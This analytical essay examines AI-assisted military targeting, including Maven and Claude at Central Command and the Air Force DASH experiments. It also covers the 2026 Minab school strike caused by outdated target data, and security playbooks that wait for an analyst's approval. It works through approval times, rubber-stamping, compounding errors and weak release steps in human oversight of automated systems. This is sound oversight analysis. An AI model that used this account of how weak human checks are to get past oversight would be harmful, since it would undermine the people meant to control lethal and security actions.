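A planned campaign involves many more people than the single operator a demonstration suggests, and much of their work comes before the fighting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out the usual sequence, as described by journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to hit. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then write the orders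 for the units that will fly. The software shortens several of these stages, but a target may have been in the database for years before anyone orders a strike on it.

### What the software replaced

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" between them. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gave the number as "six, eight, ten", so the count is clearly approximate. Analysts sometimes had to gather printouts from terminals in different places.

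Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from 2017 to 2021, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that were literally true, a program that did all the collecting could make them about 33 times as fast, even if they analysed the data no faster. Cukor was describing the problem his own project set out to solve, so he was probably complaining more than reporting a measurement. Still, the figure suggests that most of the time that could be saved is in preparation.

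Passing a target from one system to another was slow, but it also gave another person a chance to notice a mistake. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that the software's designers counted six points in the decision process at which humans took part. Computers were replacing humans at three of those points, and at another the human was becoming a supervisor. That count comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024, before the program had a large language model.

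Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to classified military networks. Analysts can use a language model to ask questions about the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that coordinated the other parts of the program and did not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Both could be right if Claude passed the request to other software that did the ranking. Either way, the ranked list a commander receives omits most of the evidence.

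GZERO Media (2026) reported that, according to Manson, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official in Manson's book also described a fivefold increase. These are targets processed, and the military may strike only some of them.

Claude's place in the program became uncertain in 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. The Pentagon has reached agreements for SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to supply technology for classified networks.

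### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known productivity figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the software. Soldiers practise every step from finding a target to hitting it, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Probasco interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

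The smaller cell matched the larger one's performance with a hundredth of the staff, which does not mean that each decision became a hundred times faster. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. In an exercise, no real civilians live beside the targets and no enemy returns fire. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details because the military still uses the system, so it is hard to know how closely the two workloads matched.

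Army leaders wanted to go further, to 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to strike. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. In a cell of 20 people who did nothing else, each could spend 72 seconds on a target if only one person checked it, or 36 seconds if two did.

Earlier real operations were much slower than that. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used the program to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces. It shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

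The numbers were much larger in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says the program helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, as Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

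If these three counts cover the same kind of strike, the pace fell after the first day to around 330 targets a day, about a third of its opening level, and stayed close to that. This is what one would expect if planners had built up a stock of targets before the war and used much of it at once. The first day's total would then depend heavily on months of preparation and on how many aircraft and missiles were within reach. Manson, who separately reports that the military used Maven in the campaign, also cautions that the 1,000 strikes were not necessarily due to AI.

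### The time for each approval

On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could turn work that once took hours or even days into seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens a report on such systems with his statement. DefenseScoop noted that Cooper did not say which tools his command was using.

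His statement covers who decides and how much faster the surrounding work has become, but not how long the person deciding looks at each target. Only the preparation could be taking seconds, with commanders deciding as slowly as before, or commanders could equally be approving targets in seconds too.

The strike totals don't show how long officers spent on each decision. A single officer approving a thousand targets in a day, one after another and without sleep, would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers sharing the work would have almost 29 minutes for each. If commanders had approved most of the list before the war, they could have spent days on a difficult target. An outsider would need to know how many people approved strikes, when they did so and how many strikes each approval covered, but the military has published none of this. Manson argues that the military would have to disclose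 how long it takes over each decision, and how many sources it uses to check each target, before anyone could judge whether the vetting is adequate.

Defense One says Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, but Manson points out that the policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean no more than supervision. On that reading, Cooper's promise is stricter than the policy, and a later commander might be able to replace staged strikes with a veto window without violating the policy. General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early support for Ukraine, told Manson that all of this would eventually be automated.

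Manson's book contains the closest thing to a public description of an approver at work. An army artillery officer who was at first sceptical of the software came to agree with its detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media reports that the officer could see little of why the software had flagged each one.

That sounds like rubber-stamping, but the anecdote doesn't show whether the officer also accepted wrong detections. Some of the detections probably were wrong. In tests reported in 2024, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's own analysts, and it did worse outside deserts. CSIS says the software's performance has improved dramatically since then, but the evidence it cites is about output rather than errors.

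The officer was also accepting detections, an early step, so other people could still have stopped a strike, but they may have assumed the officer had checked. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine. Even a careful commander at the last step may not catch an error in the underlying data. Investigators suspect such an error in the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

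Supporters of the project argue that better intelligence spares civilians. One former team member wrote that a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which did not use Maven and killed ten civilians, would not have happened if the technology had arrived sooner. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm in Somalia, where the military first used the project's algorithms. More than half of those algorithms' detections were wrong, according to Kraus, so the Somali results are weak evidence about the version in use today.

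### Six thousand options in an hour

The US Air Force has published times for similar work, though only from simulations. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies wrote planning tools on the spot, working with the air battle managers who would use them. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during combat. The Air Force divides that job into separate decisions, and each experiment focused on one.

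DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target, which is the matching step in Maven's workflow. Six companies and a team of military programmers took part. When an order to deal with a target appeared, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. In DefenseScoop's report from the event, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, one battle manager said the process had taken about ten minutes without the software.

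The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

No approver could review all of that output. Reading 6,000 options in an hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take 300 hours. At 20 problems an hour, an approver has three minutes per problem, which is enough to compare two or three options from the top of the list. The approver still makes the final choice, but without considering the nearly 300 options that the software ranked lower. An approver who wants to control the outcome therefore needs to know how the software ranks options.

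The quality of the options was less impressive than their number. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, said the tools, after only two weeks of programming, made errors about as often as humans did. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, so roughly 90 of the 300 options for each problem would have been invalid. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised the valid share to more than 90 percent.

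Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who worked with Ohlund's team, was more guarded about the same experiment. He told reporters that not all of the machine's plans would have worked and that a human would have to check them "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* adds that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The two officers' accounts are consistent, since tools that err as often as people do will still produce many plans that fail.

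Subtle mistakes take time to check for. Anyone can reject a plan that sends a ship across a desert, but to notice that a plan uses the wrong sensor, the approver has to know the weather over the target and what each sensor can see through, and may have to look both up. That could easily take longer than the eight seconds the software needed to write the plan.

The published speed gains for DASH 2 range from 16 to 400 times. The largest compares the average time per course of action. By the general's figures, human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds. But a commander who needs only one good plan doesn't benefit from the other nine. Measured by the time to produce the whole set, the software was 120 times as fast. Ohlund put the gain at 16 times, which would cut the battle manager's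 ten minutes to a little under 40 seconds.

### What DASH 3 compared

Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had a harder task in DASH 3, in September 2025. They had to write complete courses of action, including the refuelling, surveillance and other support that an attack needs. Some problems were ordinary, such as planning an air strike, but in others the crews had to protect a disabled navy ship or investigate a strange electromagnetic signal.

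The software produced plans in under a minute, up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were valid. These figures come from Ohlund and from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They are slightly inconsistent, because cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves nearly two minutes, so the 90 percent may come from a different set of tasks.

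The study also compares the best of several tools with typical human crews. A fairer test would have compared the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and electronic weapons, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and the organisers kept them under stress. Crews and software received the same roughly 20 pages of briefing documents, and under pressure the humans forgot or misremembered parts of them.

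The best tool's developers had helped it by cleaning up all the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan forces can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, cutting this one by 90 percent would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent.

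The simulation also could not fully handle weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. Two months earlier, the general had cited a sensor unsuited to the weather as an example of a subtle error. The 97 percent may therefore come from a test with few chances to make that kind of mistake.

These limitations don't invalidate the result. Real crews also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a tool that keeps track of the details in a long briefing would help them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. But someone still has to complete the other 20 percent, which adds to the minute the software takes.

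A tool that is right 97 percent of the time also changes the approver's situation. Suppose approver B from the earlier example still refuses 55 percent of bad proposals and 5 percent of good ones.

| Per 1,000 plans | Human plans, 48% valid | Best tool's plans, 97% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 520 | 30 |
| Bad plans that B refuses | 286 | about 16 |
| Good plans that B refuses | 24 | about 49 |
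| Share of refusals that are right | 92% | about 25% |

B's refusals of the human plans are nearly always right, but three out of four refusals of the tool's plans are mistakes, even though B is just as good at telling good plans from bad. Colleagues who see good strikes held up will probably tell B to trust the software. If B gives in and approves everything, about 30 bad plans in every 1,000 will go ahead instead of about 14.

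### Smaller gains with people in the count

The largest gains in these experiments came when software worked alone. The Air Force also reported two results for people and software working together, and both showed much smaller gains.

DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with an earlier step, deciding which actions are possible and permissible against a target or anything else in the battle. Battle managers worked through one scenario without help, then a similar one with the new tools. Their average decision time fell sevenfold with the software, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Practice may explain some of the drop, since every crew did the unassisted scenario first.

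The other comes from a larger trial in May 2026, which linked tools for all three decisions into one process. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the first tool recommended ways to act on a target, the second ranked the weapons, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they completed five or six in the same time. This is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and the Air Force was still analysing its data when DefenseScoop reported on the trial in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

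| Trial | Who did the work | Reported gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Crews with software | 7 times |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Software alone | 16 to 400 times |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Software alone | Up to 10 times (90% less time) |
| Linked tools, May 2026 | One crew with software | 5 to 6 times |

The tasks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but Sochia's crew took about ten minutes per task, while software in the earlier trials wrote its recommendations in seconds. The crew probably spent much of that time reading, checking and choosing, which better software may not shorten much.

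Linking tools also lets errors build up. If each of the three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, only 73 percent of the final plans would be free of error. The person reviewing a finished plan might have no easy way to tell which tool had gone wrong.

Even the times for crews with software cover only preparing the proposal, and leave out the general's decision on whether to release it. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, and that the manager's job is to "package the options for the general".

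The Air Force continued the series in 2026 with problems that have no perfect answer, so crews must weigh one risk against another. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports faster work but gives no times or error rates. Such problems are closer to what a commander faces in a war, but they are harder to score. Evaluators may disagree about which plans were bad, and unless they agree, they cannot tell whether an approver is catching the bad ones.

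## The Minab school strike: a prepared target that was out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning classes. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base. US officers appear to have attacked the school because an old database entry still described it as a military site.

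Satellite images show the building inside the base in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated it from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, lists other visible changes, including a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls in blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows a crowd playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

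The evidence that the missile was American is also strong. The investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed Tomahawk fragments from the site. According to ProPublica, the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike. Lowell traced that claim to an early intelligence assessment that officials dismissed almost at once (*Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*).

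Accounts of the attack conflict. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the school in rapid succession, while Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports at least six hits inside the naval compound and one on the school. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a father told reporters that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the door when a missile hit. If both times are right, two hits were more than half an hour apart, and officers might have been able to check the first result before the next missile arrived.

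Reported death tolls range from at least 165, in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), to nearly 200, in Xinhua. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts the total at about 180. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children, while Katrina Manson's investigation for Bloomberg put the number of children killed at 120.

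### A correction in the wrong system

Manson's investigation appeared in June, and InoSMI, a website that translates foreign news into Russian, published a version as *Обо всем знали* (2026). According to this account, an intelligence analyst studying possible targets noticed that a school now stood where the military had recorded a naval facility. The analyst entered a note in a digital tool in 2019, but commanders never received it because the tool had no link to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official source for developing targets. Other staff checked the location several times in later years without changing the entry.

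These details come from unnamed people, and versions differ. The New York Times earlier reported that the analyst told one other person about the school. One of CNN's sources also said a separate surveillance tool had detected the change, which supports Manson's account unless both reporters were talking to the same person.

People briefed on the military's investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data.

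Minab was one case of a known problem with outdated target data. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In the mid-2010s, some entries for Syria were 10 to 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets there, which took more than a year.

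### How a target reaches the strike list

The Minab base was a deliberate target, the military's term for one that staff select well before an attack. US doctrine has a six-phase cycle for such targets. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, and specialists work out which weapons would suit them. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the strike, and analysts assess the result.

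A target must go through several checks before a strike. During development, analysts describe what an object is and what it does, and confirm that it is a lawful military target. Vetting tests whether the intelligence behind this description is accurate. Validation tests whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A commander can then approve it. Someone who assumes during validation that the target is a naval building may reason correctly and still validate a strike on a school.

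The Decoder reports that formal vetting is optional under military doctrine, although Just Security finds that the same doctrine requires target data to be current. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

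Military lawyers also examine targets at each level of command. Just Security argues that their review would not have exposed the mistake if they relied on the same DIA classification. Three reviewers who each catch half of all errors would together miss only one in eight if they used separate evidence, but they would all miss an error in a database entry that all three relied on.

Revalidation therefore needs a fresh source, and its timing should depend on how quickly the facts can change. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so someone has to check its position just before the attack. A building rarely changes its use overnight, so checking the December image would have been enough in Minab. Former military leaders told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers would also have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before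 the strike. They were describing the normal process, and it is not publicly known what, if anything, reviewers checked in this case.

### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

On 7 July CNN reported that the military's own systems had warned about the age of the intelligence. According to Common Dreams, three unnamed sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages that the information behind the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Xinhua's summary says both the MIDB and MARS showed that staff had to update the Iranian entries before using them.

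According to the Turkish outlet Harici, staff needed a senior officer's approval to add a target to a strike list. CNN's sources said commanders gave that approval despite the warnings, for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. Two of them said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If the reports are right, the strike went ahead even though a human approval step was in place and a machine had supplied a relevant warning. The approval was for the list, so the launch still needed a later order. The reported warnings were about old data in general, and nobody has reported that a senior commander knew a school was on the list.

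The government has not published records that would confirm CNN's account or offered a detailed alternative. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage review, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts would normally go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked them to. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage.

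The general submitted a report in April. Admiral Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", but Central Command still had the report in July. In June, the president expressed doubt that anyone would establish responsibility (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). Yet the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, an unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026). Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, the closest thing to an official acknowledgement. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of 22 September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

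The secrecy may also have meant that commanders had to approve further targets without knowing how the mistake had happened. Cohen's sources say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders were still launching strikes against Iran.

### Whether AI played a part

The main dispute is over AI's role. Officials have said that AI was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's sources blame humans. They argue that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base had probably been on a list for a long time. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports growing indications that the military used the Maven Smart System to select the target and that Maven adopted the wrong classification from the database.

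AI cannot have caused the original mistake, because the building had become a school by 2016 and Project Maven began only in 2017. But Maven may have passed the old entry along and made it look more thoroughly checked than it was. Just Security raises this possibility, warning that such software can give an inherited error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

To settle the matter, investigators would have to say whether the target went through Maven and, if it did, what the screen showed about the age of the intelligence. The Decoder's headline links AI target selection with the missed note, but the article gives no evidence that AI proposed this building, only that the military used AI widely in the same campaign.

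### Bad data, too little time or a weak release step

Three explanations for the failure are plausible, and all may be true. Removing any one of the causes might have saved the school.

Bad data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. News organisations with different sources agree that the target's entry was badly out of date, and military experts told Semafor that a target identified as a school would have been taken off the list. Correcting the entry in 2019 would therefore probably have prevented the strike. Bad data does not explain why nobody looked at a recent image before using such an old entry.

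Under this explanation, the database entry was right when someone first wrote it, but the coordinates for the 2026 attack were already wrong when officers created them. An expiry date on the strike plan would not have helped, since even a plan written that morning would have contained the old mistake. Each important fact in a staged action needs its own date, and the approver needs to see the oldest one.

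The argument that analysts were short of time rests mainly on CNN's sources. According to Xinhua's summary, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts had to start with high-priority targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to US forces. They did not get to many lower-priority targets, including the one in Minab, before the attack.

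The workload was heavy. If the North Korean effort covered 3,000 targets in a year, staff refreshed about eight a day. At that rate, the roughly 1,000 targets hit on the first day in Iran would have taken four months to refresh. There may also have been too few staff. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, because the field had declined while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. Even so, he saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

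Time pressure explains less in Minab than it would in a nuclear alarm, where incoming missiles limit the time to decide. The United States and Israel chose when to start this war. The building could not move, and ordinary satellite images already showed that it had become a school. Commanders could have postponed strikes on every fixed target with old data until someone had checked it. They might have lost some surprise, particularly against ships or troops at a base, but that is a reason to check such targets first rather than strike them unchecked.

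For staging in general, the number of actions ready for release should therefore depend on how many actions people can revalidate, regardless of how many the software can prepare. Ranking targets by threat makes sense for choosing what to hit first, but checking them in that order leaves buildings that pose little threat until last, even if a mistake there would kill many civilians.

The remaining explanation is that the release step let commanders approve targets without properly considering the warnings. It is the most troubling of the three for anyone who relies on human approval, but it also has the weakest evidence, a few anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation. To call it rubber-stamping, an evaluator would need to know how many targets with warnings the commanders refused or sent back for checking, and that number isn't public.

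A sensible officer could easily come to disregard such warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 targets have a warning and that four of those 400 have become civilian sites. An officer who ignores every warning will be right about 396 of the 400, and rejecting every target with a warning would lose those 396 legitimate targets. It is more useful to compare the 400 with recent images. At 15 minutes each, this would take 100 hours, or ten hours for a team of ten, and would probably catch a change as obvious as the one in Minab. Sites without a recent image would take longer.

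A designer can make this response more likely by blocking approval until someone records a new check and the evidence used. Commanders would want an override for urgent cases, such as a missile launcher about to fire, though a naval building that has been on a list for years would rarely be one. The override could require a named officer to give a reason, so that bypassing a warning takes more effort than approving a target without one.

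### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security regards this duty as customary law, which also binds countries that have not joined. A related rule requires attackers to presume a school is civilian when in doubt.

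What is feasible depends on time, resources and conditions. Just Security doubts that the Minab strike could meet the standard, because the target was a fixed site that US forces could observe freely and unclassified images showed its civilian use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues more broadly in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that because targeting systems can flag old data and prompt users to look at newer images, failing to set up these functions properly or keep the data recent would itself breach the duty. If CNN's sources are right, though, the flags worked, and the complaint would apply less to the people who configured the software than to the commanders who approved the list.

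The military's strongest available defence is that officers acted on a reasonable belief. US practice accepts an honest and reasonable mistake about a target, because commanders can act only on what they know at the time, and an officer could ordinarily expect a DIA classification to be reliable. That defence is much weaker if the same officer saw an instruction in the database to have the information checked again before using it.

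Breaking this duty is not automatically a war crime. International prosecutors would generally have to prove intent, and according to Just Security, a mistake based on old data would probably not qualify. To hold a commander responsible for subordinates' acts, prosecutors would need evidence that the commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Warnings that hundreds of entries were old would probably not meet that standard, since they did not single out the school.

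Dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge under US military law. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently or deliberately failed to perform it. They would need to tie the failure to a particular person, which may be difficult when the analyst, the DIA, Central Command's staff and the approving officer each handled only part of the process.

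### What Central Command changed

Central Command has since tightened how it reviews and updates planned targets before it authorizes strikes. It also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's account of a Bloomberg report from September. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets.

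These changes suit the mistake in Minab quite well. Some targeting experts told Manson that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to examine. The school had been online for years, so even a crude comparison might have found it. Software can also repeat the check for thousands of targets shortly before a strike, which analysts could not do by hand in the rush before the war.

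The military has published no error rates for the new checks, so their effect on safety is hard to judge. They might still miss a small school with no website. Better detection will help only if someone checks the target after a warning, and CNN's sources describe commanders who already had warnings and approved the targets anyway. Frequent false alarms would make warnings easier to dismiss.

The old database also remains a weakness. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence records, so when it finds a mistake, an analyst still has to change the entry. Otherwise the wrong description will stay in the database for the next planners, as it did after the analyst's note in 2019. A Pentagon targeting document revised in April and seen by Manson calls for everyone involved to share standardised intelligence and stop depending on local databases. According to the document, the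 military has not yet found a single way to connect its many targeting systems.

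## Security playbooks that wait for an analyst's approval

A company's security tools often come from different makers. One program monitors the laptops, another filters network traffic and a third manages user accounts. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms connect these tools, so that an alert from one can trigger an action in another. A SOAR platform usually gets its alerts from a SIEM, a program that collects activity logs from across the network and searches them for anything unusual.

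The platform runs playbooks, which are written or coded sequences of steps for responding to a given kind of alert. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a playbook as a combination of an incident response plan and a business continuity plan, so a good one allows for what the company must keep running. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, worked on the document with the Australians and other partners, according to its *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*.

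*BlueSTAR* (2026), a proposed design for autonomous network defence, points out that companies long ago automated how they detect attacks and carry out responses, but left analysts to decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. A playbook that stops for approval follows the same division of work.

### What the click sets off

In LimaCharlie's workflow, the response is almost complete before anyone clicks. A rule fires on the launch of any program whose file name ends in mimikatz.exe, procdump.exe or pypykatz.exe. An intruder could evade it by renaming the file, and it could also fire on ordinary repairs, because administrators use ProcDump, a Microsoft diagnostic tool, for those. The company calls the rule a simplified illustration and says a real one would also check things like the command that started the program.

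When the rule fires, the software prepares two data packets, one for each answer the analyst can give. Both contain the computer's name, the file's location and the identifier of the monitoring program on that computer. One also contains the instruction "isolate", and the other "monitor".

When the analyst clicks Approve, the playbook, a short script, orders the isolation and records who approved it. The script uses its own stored key rather than the analyst's, so the company has to be careful about who can join the chat channel.

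LimaCharlie also lets a company send the analyst's answer to an AI agent, which then takes further action. This is not fully a staged action, because the analyst answers before the agent has chosen what to do.

### Silence, nights and repeated requests

LimaCharlie's example treats ten minutes of silence as a refusal. *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from the search and monitoring software company Elastic, also tells designers never to treat silence as approval. Its sample workflow times out after 30 minutes, but if a designer forgets to set a limit, the request stays open indefinitely. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* says that a request to remove a file in Defender, the company's security software, expires after seven days and is treated as rejected.

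None of these defaults stops an intruder, which matters most when nobody is at work. In August 2023 attackers broke into a medical research lab, and the first sign appeared at about 4:00 on a Friday morning. Microsoft says its software contained the stolen account automatically. If the lab had used LimaCharlie's example settings with nobody on duty, an approval request sent at 4:00 would have expired at 4:10, and the intruder could have continued for the rest of the night.

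Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five full-time people once holidays and illness are included. A small company can buy this cover from a firm with its own night shift. It could also prepare isolation for an analyst's approval by day and pre-authorize it at night, at least for office laptops, since mistakenly isolating a laptop does little harm while its owner is asleep. Pre-authorizing isolation at night would be a poor rule for a server that processes orders overnight.

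LimaCharlie's limit of one request per computer per hour is also a weakness at night. If the first request lapses after ten minutes, the intruder can start the tool again, and no new request will go out for another 50 minutes. Because the limit applies to each computer separately, an intruder who runs the tool on 40 machines still produces 40 requests. At three minutes each, one analyst would need two hours to answer them. A single request covering all 40 would be faster to answer, but one careless approval could then disconnect a whole department.

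Elastic warns that requests paused for safety can pile up unnoticed. Once more than a few are waiting, it says, reviewers need a list showing each request's age, owner, severity and target.

### The evidence beside the button

The analyst in LimaCharlie's example gets a computer name and a file name. The analyst has to look elsewhere, within the ten minutes allowed, to find out whether the user is an administrator or whether the company has hired someone to test its defences that week.

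Elastic recommends starting the approval request with the exact decision, followed by the supporting evidence, the target, the expected effect and what will happen if the reviewer declines or does nothing. In its example, customers of an online shop cannot check out because one server is using old prices. The workflow searches the last 30 minutes of error logs, has an AI agent write an analysis and then asks a person whether to clear the stored prices on that server.

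This request is much fuller, but its evidence is less independent than it looks. The search counts only errors that contain the words "stale pricing cache", so it cannot find a different explanation. The agent also receives the proposed remedy in its instructions and has to judge whether it fits the evidence. A reviewer may take the count and the analysis as two separate checks that support the proposal, although the designer chose the remedy before either ran. Elastic itself cautions that the count does not establish the cause.

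Explanations also take time to produce. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), an experimental defence system, decides in under a tenth of a second, and most of its delay comes from describing the incident in ordinary language.

### What an approval record should hold

Elastic lists five things that a record should bind together.

| The record should show | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The evidence the reviewer saw | The reviewer is only accepting the machine's confidence |
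| The exact action and target | The approval may cover more than the reviewer intended |
| Who decided, and when | Nobody is accountable |
| The deadline | The action may run after the facts have changed |
| What ran, and whether it worked | Nobody knows whether the problem is solved |

Even the published examples fall short of this in places. LimaCharlie's script has a field for the reason a computer was not isolated, which is meant to distinguish a refusal from a time-out. But the software reports "denied" in both cases, and only another field, which gives the responder as "timeout", shows that nobody answered. A manager who counted refusals from the first field would mistake time-outs for analysts' decisions, and might conclude that the analysts were reviewing requests carefully.

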